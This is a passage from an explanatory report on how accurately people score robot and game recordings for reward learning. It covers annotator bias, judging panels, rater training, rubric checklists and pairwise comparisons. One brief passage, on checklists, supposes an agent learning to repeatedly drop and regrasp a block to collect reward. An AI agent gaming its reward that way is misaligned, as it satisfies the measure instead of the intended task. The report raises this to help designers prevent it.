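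The experts knew whether each attempt had succeeded, and 37.4% of the attempts were failures. That could inflate agreement, because everyone can give a low score to a known failure, but the experts must have agreed about much more than the outcome. Success had a rank correlation of only 0.53 with their average score. If we treat that as an ordinary correlation, success explains about 28% of the variation in the average scores, and removing it would lower the single-expert ICC only from 0.88 to about 0.84.

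Even with this level of agreement, a single expert's score has a noticeable error. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, an ICC of 0.88 implies a typical error of 2.5 × √0.12, or about 0.87 points, which is roughly 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores this accurate are good enough to rank most recordings correctly, but not to place a frame worth 0.75 reliably above a threshold of 0.7.

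Liu and colleagues collected one score for a whole recording, so the experts could consider everything they had seen before choosing a number. A reward sketch needs a value for every frame. Cao and colleagues came closer to that by having 12 annotators place numeric progress points along robot recordings. But their 76% acceptance rate is the share of annotations that two reviewers passed without revision, and two accepted curves for the same recording could still differ noticeably.

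## Where do the errors in people's numbers come from?

If two labellers give the same frame different numbers, at least one of them is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which one or why. Finding out requires a task with a known answer. Booth, Mundnich and Narayanan (2018) used a very simple one in *A Novel Method for Human Bias Correction of Continuous-Time Annotations*. Ten people watched videos that showed only green, and moved a slider between 0 and 1 to match its intensity. The researchers controlled the colour, so they knew the correct value at every moment. One video lasted 267 seconds and held some shades steady for a while. The other lasted 178 seconds and changed throughout.

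### Matching a shade of green

*Generating Labels for Regression of Subjective Constructs using Triplet Embeddings* (Mundnich, Booth and colleagues, 2019) lists several errors in the curves of annotators who rated the intensity of green in a video, even though the task required no opinion about a robot and no idea of progress. The last two columns of the table are inferences about reward sketching, because these annotators had to keep up with the video and could not go back.

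| Error | In the green task | With scrubbing and redrawing | Could a written rule remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | The slider follows a change late, and some people are slower than others | Mostly disappears | No |
| Overshoot | After a fast change, the slider goes too far | Mostly disappears | No |
| Unsteady plateaus | The slider wanders while the colour stays the same, mainly because people keep correcting themselves | Easy to fix with one flat stroke | Partly: "keep the curve level unless something changes" |
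| Drifting bias | The curve runs too high for a while, then too low | Fixable within a clip, but not between clips | Partly, with anchors to return to |
| Different scales | One person's 0.8 is another's 0.6 | Remains | Partly, with more anchors |

Reaction delay would be a serious problem if labellers couldn't scrub through the video. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual lag in human feedback at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, or two to eight frames of the stacking task. A 50-frame apple clip covers less than a second of play, so anyone scoring it live would still be reacting to the opening frames when it ended. A labeller who can stop at a frame and redraw the curve avoids this problem, but still has to decide what number to give the frame.

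Averaging several people's annotations still left considerable error. Mundnich and colleagues used a program to correct the annotators' delays and average the results, then stretched and shifted the averaged curve to fit the true signal as closely as possible. The mean squared error was still 0.00489 for the longer video and 0.00304 for the shorter one, which means typical errors of about 0.07 and 0.055. A project that pays one contractor per clip can't average or fit the curve this way, because it has only one person's annotations and no true signal.

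According to *Trapezoidal Segment Sequencing* (Booth and Narayanan, 2020), annotators capture trends more reliably than they assign values. For example, someone using a slider to rate the brightness of a changing green color might move it in the right direction at every change, but still rate the same shade 0.4 at the start and 0.55 three minutes later.

### A bent scale

Let x be the true intensity of a shade of green and g(x) the number an annotator gives it. In *Fifty shades of green*, Booth and Narayanan (2020) present evidence from a controlled study that the distortion between the two can be modelled with monotonic functions, so a weaker green never gets a higher number than a stronger one. For example, if g(x) = x², true intensities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 become 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64. The order stays the same, but two equal steps of 0.3 become steps of 0.21 and 0.39.

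A distortion like this doesn't affect a reward model that learns only which frames are better, but it can lead an agent that adds up the numbers to the wrong behaviour. In the earlier example, squaring the rewards gave the steady clip a lower total than the clip that started beside the apple.

The order is preserved only while g stays the same, though. If a labeller becomes more generous during the day, a mediocre frame labelled in the afternoon can get a higher number than a better one labelled in the morning. This drift can make the order between clips wrong even when every curve has the right shape.

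Monotonic distortion also limits how much anchors can reduce error. Suppose a labeller always matches the anchors at 0.5 and 0.75 and never reverses the order of two frames. Any frame that belongs between those anchors then gets a number between them, so its error is at most 0.25. Keeping every error within 0.05 this way would require anchors 0.05 apart, or 21 anchors from 0 to 1. Booth and colleagues instead correct the curve afterwards by asking people to compare steady stretches of it three at a time. *People make mistakes* (Booth and Narayanan, 2024) corrects ratings of violence in films.

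### One-minute tests for labellers

Researchers can also use a task with a known answer to screen people before hiring them. In *Knowing Your Annotator*, Barthet, Trivedi and colleagues (2023) built two one-minute tests. People turn a mouse wheel as a green screen gets brighter or darker in one test, and as a tone rises or falls in the other. Ten trained annotators at the University of Malta took both tests. The researchers recruited another 25 people as crowdworkers and kept the ten with the best results.

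The main score, signed differential agreement, depends only on whether the person's curve and the true signal move in the same direction at each step. It is 1 if they always do, 0 if they do half the time and −1 if they never do.

| Measure | Trained, brightness | Trained, pitch | Crowd, brightness | Crowd, pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed differential agreement | 0.09 | 0.20 | −0.30 | −0.34 |
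| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.16 | −0.13 |
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Even the trained annotators' ratings moved in the right direction at only about 55% of the steps for brightness and 60% for pitch. Delay probably explains part of this, since an annotator who reacts late when the signal reverses keeps moving the rating the wrong way until they react. The selected crowdworkers matched the signal's direction at about a third of the steps, the rate expected from guessing between up, down and no change.

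Cronbach's alpha barely distinguishes the two groups, because it measures the consistency of a whole group's average. It equals the consistency form of the ICC for an average of all raters. Booth and Narayanan report 0.97 for that ICC in the original green task and call it high agreement. The crowdworkers' results show that a group can reach such a value even when its individual curves are poor.

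After the tests, everyone traced how engaging 30 one-minute game videos were. Barthet and colleagues predicted that people with an average test score below 0 would also be unreliable on the videos, judged against the rest of their own group. The prediction was right for 16 of the 20 people, but all ten crowdworkers failed at both stages. Among the ten trained annotators, it was right for only six. Three of the others failed the tests but did well on the videos, and one passed the tests but fell just short on the videos. A rule of trusting every trained annotator and no crowdworker would have been right for 19 of the 20. The groups differed in setting as well as training, since the trained annotators all used the same equipment in one room, with a researcher there to answer questions.

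Such a test could catch a contractor who has misunderstood the task or isn't paying attention. It would not catch Ben, who draws every curve at half height, because his curves move in the right direction at every step. A screening test for numeric reward would have to compare the height of each curve with the specified value.

### Judging one item at a time

Psychologists were studying scale errors with lights, tones and lines long before anyone labelled robot videos. *A sequential model of two-choice intensity identification* describes an identification task, in which a person sees or hears one stimulus at a time, such as a light at one of several preset brightnesses, and says which level it is. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed such experiments and found that people could reliably identify only about seven levels of a single quality, and about six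 for the pitch of a tone. *Autocorrelation in category judgement* gives a limit of five for identification without error. People exceed this limit only when a physical reference splits the range in two, and they can then identify up to five levels in each part.

The apple instructions have five anchors for rewards from 0 to 1 (drawn at heights from 0 to 10), which reaches the stricter limit of five. Suppose a labeller can sort frames into only five evenly spaced levels. The level at 0.75 then covers everything from 0.625 to 0.875, including frames on both sides of the 0.7 threshold, and the labeller could not separate them by drawing more carefully. Rounding to the nearest level causes a typical error of 0.25/√12, or about 0.07, even if the labeller never picks the wrong level. A specification with 21 anchors would have far more than people can remember, so the pictures would have to stay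 on the screen.

This limit applies to items that people judge one at a time. Someone who scrubs back and forth through a video can see that the apple is slightly larger in frame 30 than in frame 20, even if both frames belong to the same remembered level. The limit should therefore affect the overall height of a curve more than its shape.

*Autocorrelation in category judgement* attributes the limit to the fact that people judge things relative to one another. Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, propose a mechanism in which people have no lasting scale in memory. They compare the current item with the one before it and work out the new answer from the old one, roughly as

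new number = last number + perceived difference.

In most identification experiments, the experimenter announces the correct answer after each trial, so participants can judge the next item against a correct number. A labeller can only compare the next clip with their own last answer, so any error in that answer carries over. If each perceived difference has an independent error of 0.05, the typical error after 16 clips is 0.05 × √16 = 0.2. The ends of the scale and the anchor pictures should keep the drift from getting much worse. Carry-over may also help explain why 41 of the 45 scorers in the button study changed their average between two viewings of the same clips.

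The apple instructions require the same height at the same distance in every video. If Stewart and colleagues are right, even a willing labeller cannot follow that rule from memory and needs something to compare with. In *Goldilocks* (2021), annotators place each new item on a scale that already displays earlier items. A reward-sketching tool could display already labelled frames in the same way, but a badly placed early frame would then mislead everyone who compared against it.

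Range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s, predicts that a score depends on the whole set of items a person has seen. In its simplest form,

score = w × range value + (1 − w) × frequency value,

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. The range value is the item's position between the lowest and highest items in the set, and the frequency value is the share of the other items that are lower.

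Suppose the weight is 0.5 and a labeller scores a frame whose correct reward is 0.6. In a set with correct rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 1, the frame has a range value of 0.6 and a frequency value of 0.8, because four of the other five frames are lower. The labeller gives it 0.7. In a set with correct rewards of 0, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, only one of the other five frames is lower, so the frequency value falls to 0.2 and the score to 0.4.

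That matters when labelling continues as the agent learns. The recordings go from mostly bad to mostly good, so a frame of the same quality would get a lower score later on. A rule against comparing clips probably wouldn't prevent this, since people may not notice they are doing it. Researchers could reduce the effect by mixing early and late recordings in every session, so that each labeller always sees a similar range of quality in similar proportions.

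Labellers are also likely to be least accurate in the middle of the scale. *Analyzing Abstraction and Hierarchical Decision-Making in Absolute Identification by Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* describes a "bow effect", in which people distinguish items better near the ends of the range. In the apple task, labellers should therefore score an apple more reliably when it is almost touching the agent than when it is at a moderate distance.

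People also misjudge distance. Kubota and Fukiage found that people place near points too far away and far points too near, which is another monotonic distortion. Specifying rewards in metres would not remove it, because the labeller has to guess the distance. A rule based on how much of the picture the apple fills would avoid that guess.

### Teaching instead of measuring

All of these errors can occur even when people are trying to measure. People who think they are training an agent may also use numbers for other purposes, such as advice or encouragement.

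In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. Participants used the mouse to send any reward from −1 to 1, and could attach a reward to an object by clicking on it. The instructions described these rewards as feedback, but 15 of the 18 participants rewarded the empty bowl or baking tray while it was still on the shelf, which Thomaz and colleagues interpret as advice about what to do next. Eight participants gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object the robot had just used.

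On average, 69.8% of rewards were positive. Most participants gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage the robot, or that they stopped using negative rewards because it did not visibly react to them. Participants also gave more rewards per action as training went on. Some said in interviews that they had realised their feedback was helping, even when it had no immediate effect.

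Calling the messages "feedback" did not stop people from giving advice, probably because they had no other way to give it. A separate button for advice might work better than a stricter rule. Labellers who sketch rewards for a recording have less reason to guide or encourage the agent, since nothing they draw can change what happens in the recording. But someone who has skipped ahead and knows that the agent will reach the apple might still raise the curve too early.

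A trainer's scores also depend on how well the agent currently behaves. For example, trainers praised the virtual dog's detour only when it followed bad behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues regard this as sensible teaching. It lets a trainer praise an imperfect step that is still an improvement, react more strongly to larger changes, and stop praising a habit once the agent has learned it.

Feedback that follows the advantage has all three properties. Suppose that, in a certain situation, a poor action leads to a total reward of 0, a passable one to 0.5 and the best one to 1. The trainer's feedback then depends on what the agent usually does there:

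| What the agent usually does | Poor action | Passable action | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor action | 0 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Passable action | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Best action | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

Every row ranks the actions correctly. But the agent is likely to try the passable action while it is still bad at the task, and to take the best action mostly after it has learned to. In the extreme case, every label for the passable action is +0.5 and every label for the best action is 0, so a reward model trained on them would score the passable action higher. Policy-dependent feedback can reverse the order of the actions, which a fixed monotonic distortion never does. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a robot that unlearned what people had taught it because its algorithm, TAMER, did not handle declining praise correctly.

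Their algorithm, COACH, treats the number as an advantage. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) find that COACH can behave sub-optimally whether people's feedback represents reward, advantage or the policy they want. They prove that a modified version, E-COACH, converges for all three.

Researchers can do a lot to reduce policy-dependent scoring by writing a specification that instructs labellers to score the situation and ignore improvement. They can make this easier by shuffling the clips and hiding which agent produced them. Participants in the dog experiment could hardly have ignored the dog's history, because the experimenters told them how good the dog was and then showed them two full rounds of its behaviour.

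Teachers can also differ in what they think deserves partial credit. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues had 36 people watch a robot play the card game Set and score each of its attempts from 1 to 10. Each card has a number, a shape, a colour and a fill, and three cards form a set if each feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. The robot had to find the only set among 12 cards. An attempt could be nearly right by including two of the correct cards or by satisfying the rule for three of the four features.

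Participants got no instructions on how to weigh the number of correct cards against the number of satisfied features. Nearly all of them gave full marks for a correct set, with an average of 9.87, but their scores for failed attempts averaged 4.20, with a standard deviation of 2.36. Georgiou and colleagues fitted a formula based on these two counts to each person's scores. It explained 84% of the variation on average, so most people were fairly consistent. Nine people gave significant weight only to the cards, seven only to the features and 20 to both.

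The researchers then used each person's formula to score ten million simulated attempts on smaller boards of eight cards, and trained a separate neural network on each set of scores. On 1,000 new boards, the best network found the correct set every time and the worst only 3.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% for random picking. The formulas contained no slips or drift, so the gap came from what people chose to credit. Any formula that gives positive weight to both quantities scores the correct set highest, but some formulas were evidently much harder to learn from. One plausible reason is that a network can check the features from the three chosen cards alone, but has to solve the whole board to know how many of those cards are correct. Participants who knew more about machine learning did not produce significantly better formulas.

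A written rule could remove almost all of this disagreement, because anyone who knows the solution can count both the cards and the features. But it would make every labeller use the same strategy, and the designers might choose a poor one. If the designers can simulate the task, they could test each candidate rule by training a model on it before paying anyone to apply it.

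## Do detailed scoring rules and rater training make scores agree?

Gymnastics judges work from written rules far more detailed than the apple instructions. A Code of Points for each apparatus sets the deductions for mistakes in a routine. Each judge on the execution panel gives a mark from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1, while other judges assess difficulty. *Judging the Judges* (Mercier and Heiniger, 2018) analysed 78,696 marks from artistic gymnastics competitions between 2013 and 2016. The sport's governing body, the FIG, had no reviewed score for many of the routines, so Mercier and Heiniger treated the median mark as correct and measured how far each judge's mark was from it.

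### How large is a judge's error?

*National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013-2016 Olympic Cycle* (Heiniger and Mercier, 2018) gives the standard deviation of the error for men's artistic gymnastics. The other two columns follow from a flawless routine's score of 10.

| Correct score | Points deducted | Typical error of one judge | Error as a share of the deductions |
|---|---|---|---|
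| 7.0 | 3.0 | 0.31 | 10% |
| 8.0 | 2.0 | 0.24 | 12% |
| 9.0 | 1.0 | 0.15 | 15% |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 18% |

Dividing the gymnastics judges' errors by ten gives 0.01 to 0.03 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.1 for the robotics experts in *Eval-Actions*. But this comparison overstates the judges' precision, because they hardly use the lower part of their scale. About 90% of marks went to routines with a median of at least 7.0. If we rescale the range from 7 to 10 to run from 0 to 1, the errors become 0.03 to 0.10. A single judge would then give a routine worth 0.75 less than 0.7 about one time in ten. The crowdworkers who scored the button-pressing robot made the corresponding error about one time in three.

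Judges' errors grow as routines get worse, probably because there are more faults to overlook or misjudge. The variance of these errors rises almost linearly as the score falls, as we would expect if judges make a separate small error on each fault. Detailed rules therefore don't remove the problem seen in the tea-making videos, where people disagreed most about mistakes. A half-trained agent's recordings resemble the 7.0 routines more than the 9.5 ones.

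Gymnastics judges do seem to share a scale, however. A judge's general tendency to be strict or generous usually shifts scores by less than 0.02 points, though it reaches 0.2 for a few judges. Mercier and Heiniger report that the FIG does not consider someone a good judge if they rank every gymnast correctly but always mark too high or too low. Ben, who draws every curve at half height, would not meet that standard.

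The median can't reveal errors that the whole panel shares. For example, earlier studies that Mercier and Heiniger review found that even expert judges with a rule book score a gymnast more generously when the previous gymnast did well. Judges also favour gymnasts from their own country, by about half the typical error in men's artistic gymnastics, but this bias has no obvious equivalent among contractors labelling a robot's performance.

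### What helps the judges?

Nearly all international judges are former gymnasts. The FIG sorts them into four categories by examination, and only the top category may judge major competitions. The men's artistic gymnastics theory examination in execution consists of 30 routines. Experience probably helps, although the direct evidence is limited. *Gaze Behavior of Referees in Sport* describes a comparison in which four experienced judges made about 12 errors and three less experienced judges made about 21, but the difference was not statistically significant.

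Artistic gymnastics also combines marks from several judges, usually five for execution, and the panel's score is the average of the middle three marks. If the marks are 8.1, 8.3, 8.4, 8.5 and 9.3, the panel's score is 8.4, whereas the plain average would be 8.52. If the judges' errors are independent and normally distributed, this trimmed average has a little under half the error of a single judge. The routine worth 0.75 on the stretched scale would then score below 0.7 less than 1% of the time.

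Mercier and Heiniger designed a way to monitor each judge over many competitions. They divide every error by the usual error for a routine of that quality, then take the root mean square:

marking score = √(average of [(mark − median) / usual error]²).

A perfect judge receives a score of 0, and an average one about 1. Without the division, someone who judged only Olympic finals would look more accurate than someone who judged beginners. The results also showed that the reference judges, whom the FIG handpicked and gave extra power over the final score, were no more accurate than the other judges.

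Trained panels can still disagree if the rules leave the standard unclear. *Judging the Judges: A General Framework* (Heiniger and Mercier, 2018) analysed judging in eight sports, including diving, figure skating and ski jumping. In seven, judges agree more as performances approach perfection, but in dressage they disagree more as horse and rider get better. Dressage judges don't agree on what a 9.0 pirouette looks like. Heiniger and Mercier suspect that the guidelines are too vague or that judges can't or won't apply them objectively.

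### Anchored scales and training with known scores

Employers have a similar problem when managers rate staff. In 1963, the psychologists Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall proposed marking the points on a rating scale with examples of behaviour, called anchors, instead of words such as "good" or "poor". People who know the job write the examples. Others then sort the examples by the quality each one illustrates and place them on the scale. Only examples that they place consistently become anchors. *Clarifying Anchored Rating Scales Based on Performance Incidents* (Sprecher, 1965) used this approach to develop scales for engineers.

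A reward-sketching team could test its anchor pictures the same way, by showing them to contractors without the heights and keeping the pictures that most contractors place at the same level. Purely verbal anchors need testing too. *Effects of verbally labeled anchor points on the distributional parameters* found that the choice of labels changed the average and skew of performance ratings, and that commonly used labels pushed ratings towards the top of the scale. Replacing "close" with "fairly close" might therefore change the rewards for the same apple.

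Frame-of-reference training teaches people how to use a rating scale. Trainers explain the standard for each aspect of performance, then trainees score examples and compare their scores with the agreed ones. According to *Beyond Rating Accuracy*, Bernardin and Buckley proposed this method in 1981 because the usual training, which warned people about common rating errors, had produced inconsistent results.

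The evidence that the training improves accuracy is fairly broad. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, combined over four times as many studies as the previous meta-analysis (1994) and concluded that the training works. *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness Using Performance Schema Accuracy* offers a reason. Trained raters' ideas of good performance were closer to the reference standard than untrained raters', and raters whose ideas were closer to it rated more accurately.

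Most of this research concerns job performance, and the benefit may not carry over to rating physical skills. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they assessed trainees' suturing and knot-tying. Training had no significant effect on reliability or validity with any of four assessment tools. The trends favoured training, so the trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

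Training would be easy to set up for the apple task. The game tracks the true distance to each apple, so a contractor could sketch a practice clip and then see the correct curve drawn over their own. With recordings of real robots, experts would usually have to agree on the practice scores first, and trainees would learn any mistakes in those scores.

### Yes-or-no checklists

A weighted checklist replaces one numeric judgement with several yes-or-no questions, each worth a fixed number of points. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test medical answers from chatbots, is the best-known example in AI. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for content that an answer should avoid. An answer's score is the sum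 of the points for every criterion it meets, divided by the highest possible total (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026).

Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a yes-or-no criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 such judgements. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they split in 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of all judgements were "met", chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, so chance-corrected agreement is only about 0.36. Experts in law and finance agreed more in *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025). Two of them judged AI answers to 101 tasks, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.589.

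Very little of the physicians' disagreement came from some being stricter than others. The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variance in the judgements, which suggests that yes-or-no questions leave little room for a personal scale. Missing information mattered more. Physicians split in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where only the medicine was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was. These categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but the pattern is a reason to fix blurred video before rewriting the rules.

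Errors on separate questions partly cancel in the total. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), people marked students' answers to economics tasks. Their agreement on several criteria was poor, yet agreement on the summed score was stable. We can estimate the effect for a checklist like HealthBench's. If both physicians make independent errors, a 22.5% split rate means that each gives the wrong answer about 13% of the time. With 11 equally weighted criteria, the total score then has a random error of about

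√(0.13 × 0.87 / 11) ≈ 0.10.

That error is no smaller than the error of a robotics expert who gives a single score from 1 to 10. It would be larger if the criteria were worth unequal points, because a mistake on an important criterion would change the score more.

### Who chooses the points?

A checklist doesn't eliminate the numeric judgement. The person who writes the checklist makes it instead of the labeller. Suppose Fay and Gus each assign ten points to the same three questions about a stacking robot:

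| Question | Clip P | Clip Q | Fay's points | Gus's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the green block end up on the red one? | Yes | No | 6 | 4 |
| Does the arm avoid hitting the blue block? | No | Yes | 2 | 3 |
| Is the movement smooth? | No | Yes | 2 | 3 |

Every labeller gives the same answers. With Fay's points, clip P scores 0.6 and clip Q scores 0.4. With Gus's points, the scores are reversed, although both consider stacking the most important. P scores higher only if stacking is worth more than the other two questions combined. Hiring more labellers would not resolve this difference, since the labellers already agree.

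Real authors also write very different checklists. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) had three people each write a checklist for the same ten business questions before seeing the AI answers they would grade. When each person graded the answers with their own checklist, only 46.7% of pairs of scores for the same answer were within ten percentage points. One answer got scores ranging from 0% to 100%. Ten questions is a small sample, and some of the difference may come from how people applied their own criteria.

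*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how the source of a checklist affects AI judges that choose the better of two answers. The judges were more accurate with human-written checklists than with AI-written ones, by a gap of 27%. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely using checklist rewards, compared AI-written checklists with one that people had revised. The revised checklist was generally stricter, so the same behaviour would tend to receive a lower reward.

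Some projects guide criterion writers in assigning points. In *PRBench*, writers first choose one of six levels of importance, such as "critically important" (8 to 10 points) or "slightly important" (1 to 3 points). Independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria, but accepting a criterion is easier than choosing the same points for it. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for giving no transparent reason why one criterion counts for more than another.

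Less important criteria can even carry more points. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, compared the points in 48 expert-written checklists with the judgments of five AI-simulated experts about which criteria were essential. In ten of the checklists, criteria that the simulated experts judged less essential tended to carry more points. The simulated experts may have been wrong in these cases and the human authors right.

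The exact points given to each criterion often matter little for deciding which of two things is better. In *From Relevance to Utility* (2026), an AI judge used checklists to compare sets of search results and agreed with human verdicts 79.3% of the time. Giving every criterion equal weight reduced agreement only to 79.0%, whereas removing the criteria for bad features reduced it to 72.8%. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) found that official weights did worse than equal ones in four of ten settings and no better in two. But the exact points do matter when an agent adds up rewards, because a clip that passes only the smoothness question scores 0.2 with Fay's points and 0.3 with Gus's.

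The author also decides how to combine the judgments on each criterion into a score. *ClinConsensus* gives no credit until an answer meets at least 10 of 30 criteria. An answer that meets nine gets 0, although adding equal points for each criterion would give it 0.3.

### From whole performances to single frames

Scoring rules that give fixed points for visible events transfer well to reward labelling, and projects such as *ACAP* already use them. For a frame-by-frame reward, labellers must also mark when each event happens. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), an AI judge and human annotators checked whether a model's reasoning met 664 criteria and which step was responsible. They agreed on 89.3% of the yes-or-no answers, but when both named a step, they chose the same one only 80.7% of the time. Video frames are much closer together than reasoning steps, so exact matches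 would be rarer. But small timing errors may not matter much. With a discount factor of 0.99, marking a grasp ten frames late reduces its value by about 10%.

The precision of a gymnastics score does not transfer to individual frames. A mark of 8.6 covers a whole routine, so errors on different faults can cancel out. A labeller who estimates the distance to an apple in one frame makes only one judgement, so there are no other errors to offset a mistake.

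A checklist also credits each achievement once. If "grips the block" is worth two points, an arm that grips the block, drops it and grips it again still gets two. A reward model that gives two points for each new grasp would give four, and the agent could learn to keep dropping the block. Preventing this requires either a record of what the agent has already done or a reward based on changes in progress, which subtracts the points when progress is lost.

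At 90 seconds a sketch, a panel of five would need 62.5 hours in total to sketch all 500 apple clips. It would be faster for all five to sketch the same 50 clips, which takes 6.25 hours in total, and use the median curve to check each person's scale before dividing up the rest. Ben's half-height curves would stand out. Some of the shared clips should also have known distances, to catch errors that all five people make.

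## Would comparisons, coarse ratings or prices serve better than scores?

Rules and training can bring people's scores closer together, but a project can also ask labellers an easier question, such as which of two clips is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractors picked the clip in which better things happened, or answered "tie" or "can't tell", usually within three to five seconds. The researchers chose this format mainly because they had found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially for the robots. They report this from experience and give no consistency figures for either format.

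### Comparing short clips

The reward model turns the comparisons into numbers. It gives every frame a reward, adds the rewards up to a total S₁ for the first clip and S₂ for the second, and assumes that

chance of preferring the first clip = 1 / (1 + e^−(S₁ − S₂)).

A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of three points means a 95% chance. Training adjusts the rewards until these chances fit the contractors' answers.

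Comparing clips provides information that the order of frames does not. In the earlier example of the steady clip and the clip that starts beside the apple, a labeller's preference between the two clips shows which total is higher, which could not be determined from frame order alone.

The labeller needs a rule for such cases, so comparisons need a specification too. Contractors comparing clips of a robot arm that should reach a target were told that being near for a while and then far is worse than staying at an intermediate distance. For a one-legged robot, they were told to judge movement to the right first and use height only to break ties. Two contractors who weighed movement and height differently would disagree about which clip was better, just as they would about scores.

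Christiano and colleagues also tested how the format affects learning. They replaced the contractors with a program that knew the true rewards. In one version the program named the better clip, and in the other it gave each clip's exact total reward, which the reward model learned to predict. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots. On the Atari games the two formats often gave different results, but neither was consistently better.

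Because the program made no errors, this experiment tests how well a reward model learns from scores, not how consistently people give them. Christiano and colleagues think the exact totals did badly on the robots because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. In the Atari games they had clipped the rewards, so the model mostly had to predict whether a reward was positive or negative. The robot result is weak evidence against reward sketches, which fall somewhere between these cases because their scale has fixed ends but the height still matters. A sketch also gives a value for every frame, whereas with a total the model must infer which frames earned it.

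The same study does show how much human error reduces the usefulness of comparisons. On the robot tasks, contractors' comparisons were between half as efficient as the program's and equally efficient, except with a four-legged robot, where people did better than the program because they followed instructions to prefer an upright robot. On most of the Atari games, human comparisons were often about as useful as 40% fewer perfect ones. Nobody ran the equivalent test with human scores.

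### How accurate does a comparison have to be?

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, measured human error in both formats. They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk with 100 people each, and assigned people at random to give numbers or to pick the larger of two items. To make the errors comparable, they turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher. Five of the tasks had known answers:

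| Task | Wrong when comparing | Wrong order from scores | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a box that a circle fills | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age of a person in a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between two cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

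Comparing two items seems to be a different and more accurate process than scoring each one. If people compared items by scoring both in their heads, the two error columns would be about equal, and they aren't. Scoring tripled the errors in the circle task, which is the closest to judging how much of the picture an apple fills. The times are less convincing because they cover the whole task, and the comparing group may have had fewer answers to give because its questions came in pairs.

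Fewer errors per answer don't guarantee a better estimate, because a comparison carries at most one bit. Shah and colleagues therefore modelled both formats. Each item has a true quality. A score is that quality plus a random error with standard deviation σ_c. In a comparison, the person perceives the difference between two qualities plus a random error with standard deviation σ_o, and reports only which item seems better. With n judgements spread evenly over d items, the best estimates have these mean squared errors:

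- from scores, dσ_c²/n
- from comparisons, C × dσ_o²/n

Comparisons are better when Cσ_o² is less than σ_c², but Shah and colleagues could only prove that C lies between 0.0008κ and 5/κ². Here κ is at most 0.25 and shrinks as the items spread further apart relative to the error. Even with κ at 0.25, C could be anything from 0.0002 to 80. The proof therefore guarantees that comparisons are better only when σ_c is at least nine times σ_o, which is little help in choosing a format.

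A standard large-sample approximation gives a more usable figure. When the items are close in quality, C is about 0.8, so comparisons win if σ_o is below roughly 1.1 times σ_c. Suppose a project collects 1,000 judgements of 50 similar clips:

| Format | Error in one judgement | Typical error of a clip's estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.10 | 0.022 |
| Comparisons, direct | 0.08 | 0.016 |
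| Comparisons, by scoring both clips mentally | 0.14 | 0.028 |

In the last row, the labeller's errors on the two clips combine to 0.10 × √2. Comparisons are worth collecting only if people compare more precisely than that, as they did in the circle task.

The advantage disappears when the clips are far apart. With a comparison error of 0.10, people will almost always recognise a difference whether it is 0.5 or 0.8, so their answers can't show which gap is larger.

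Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) later proved in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that, apart from constant factors, the error shrinks at the same rate in both formats as judgements accumulate. Which format is better therefore depends on the error in each judgement, not on the size of the project. This supports the 2014 paper's advice to try both formats on a few items with known answers. The apple game would suit such a trial because its distances are known.

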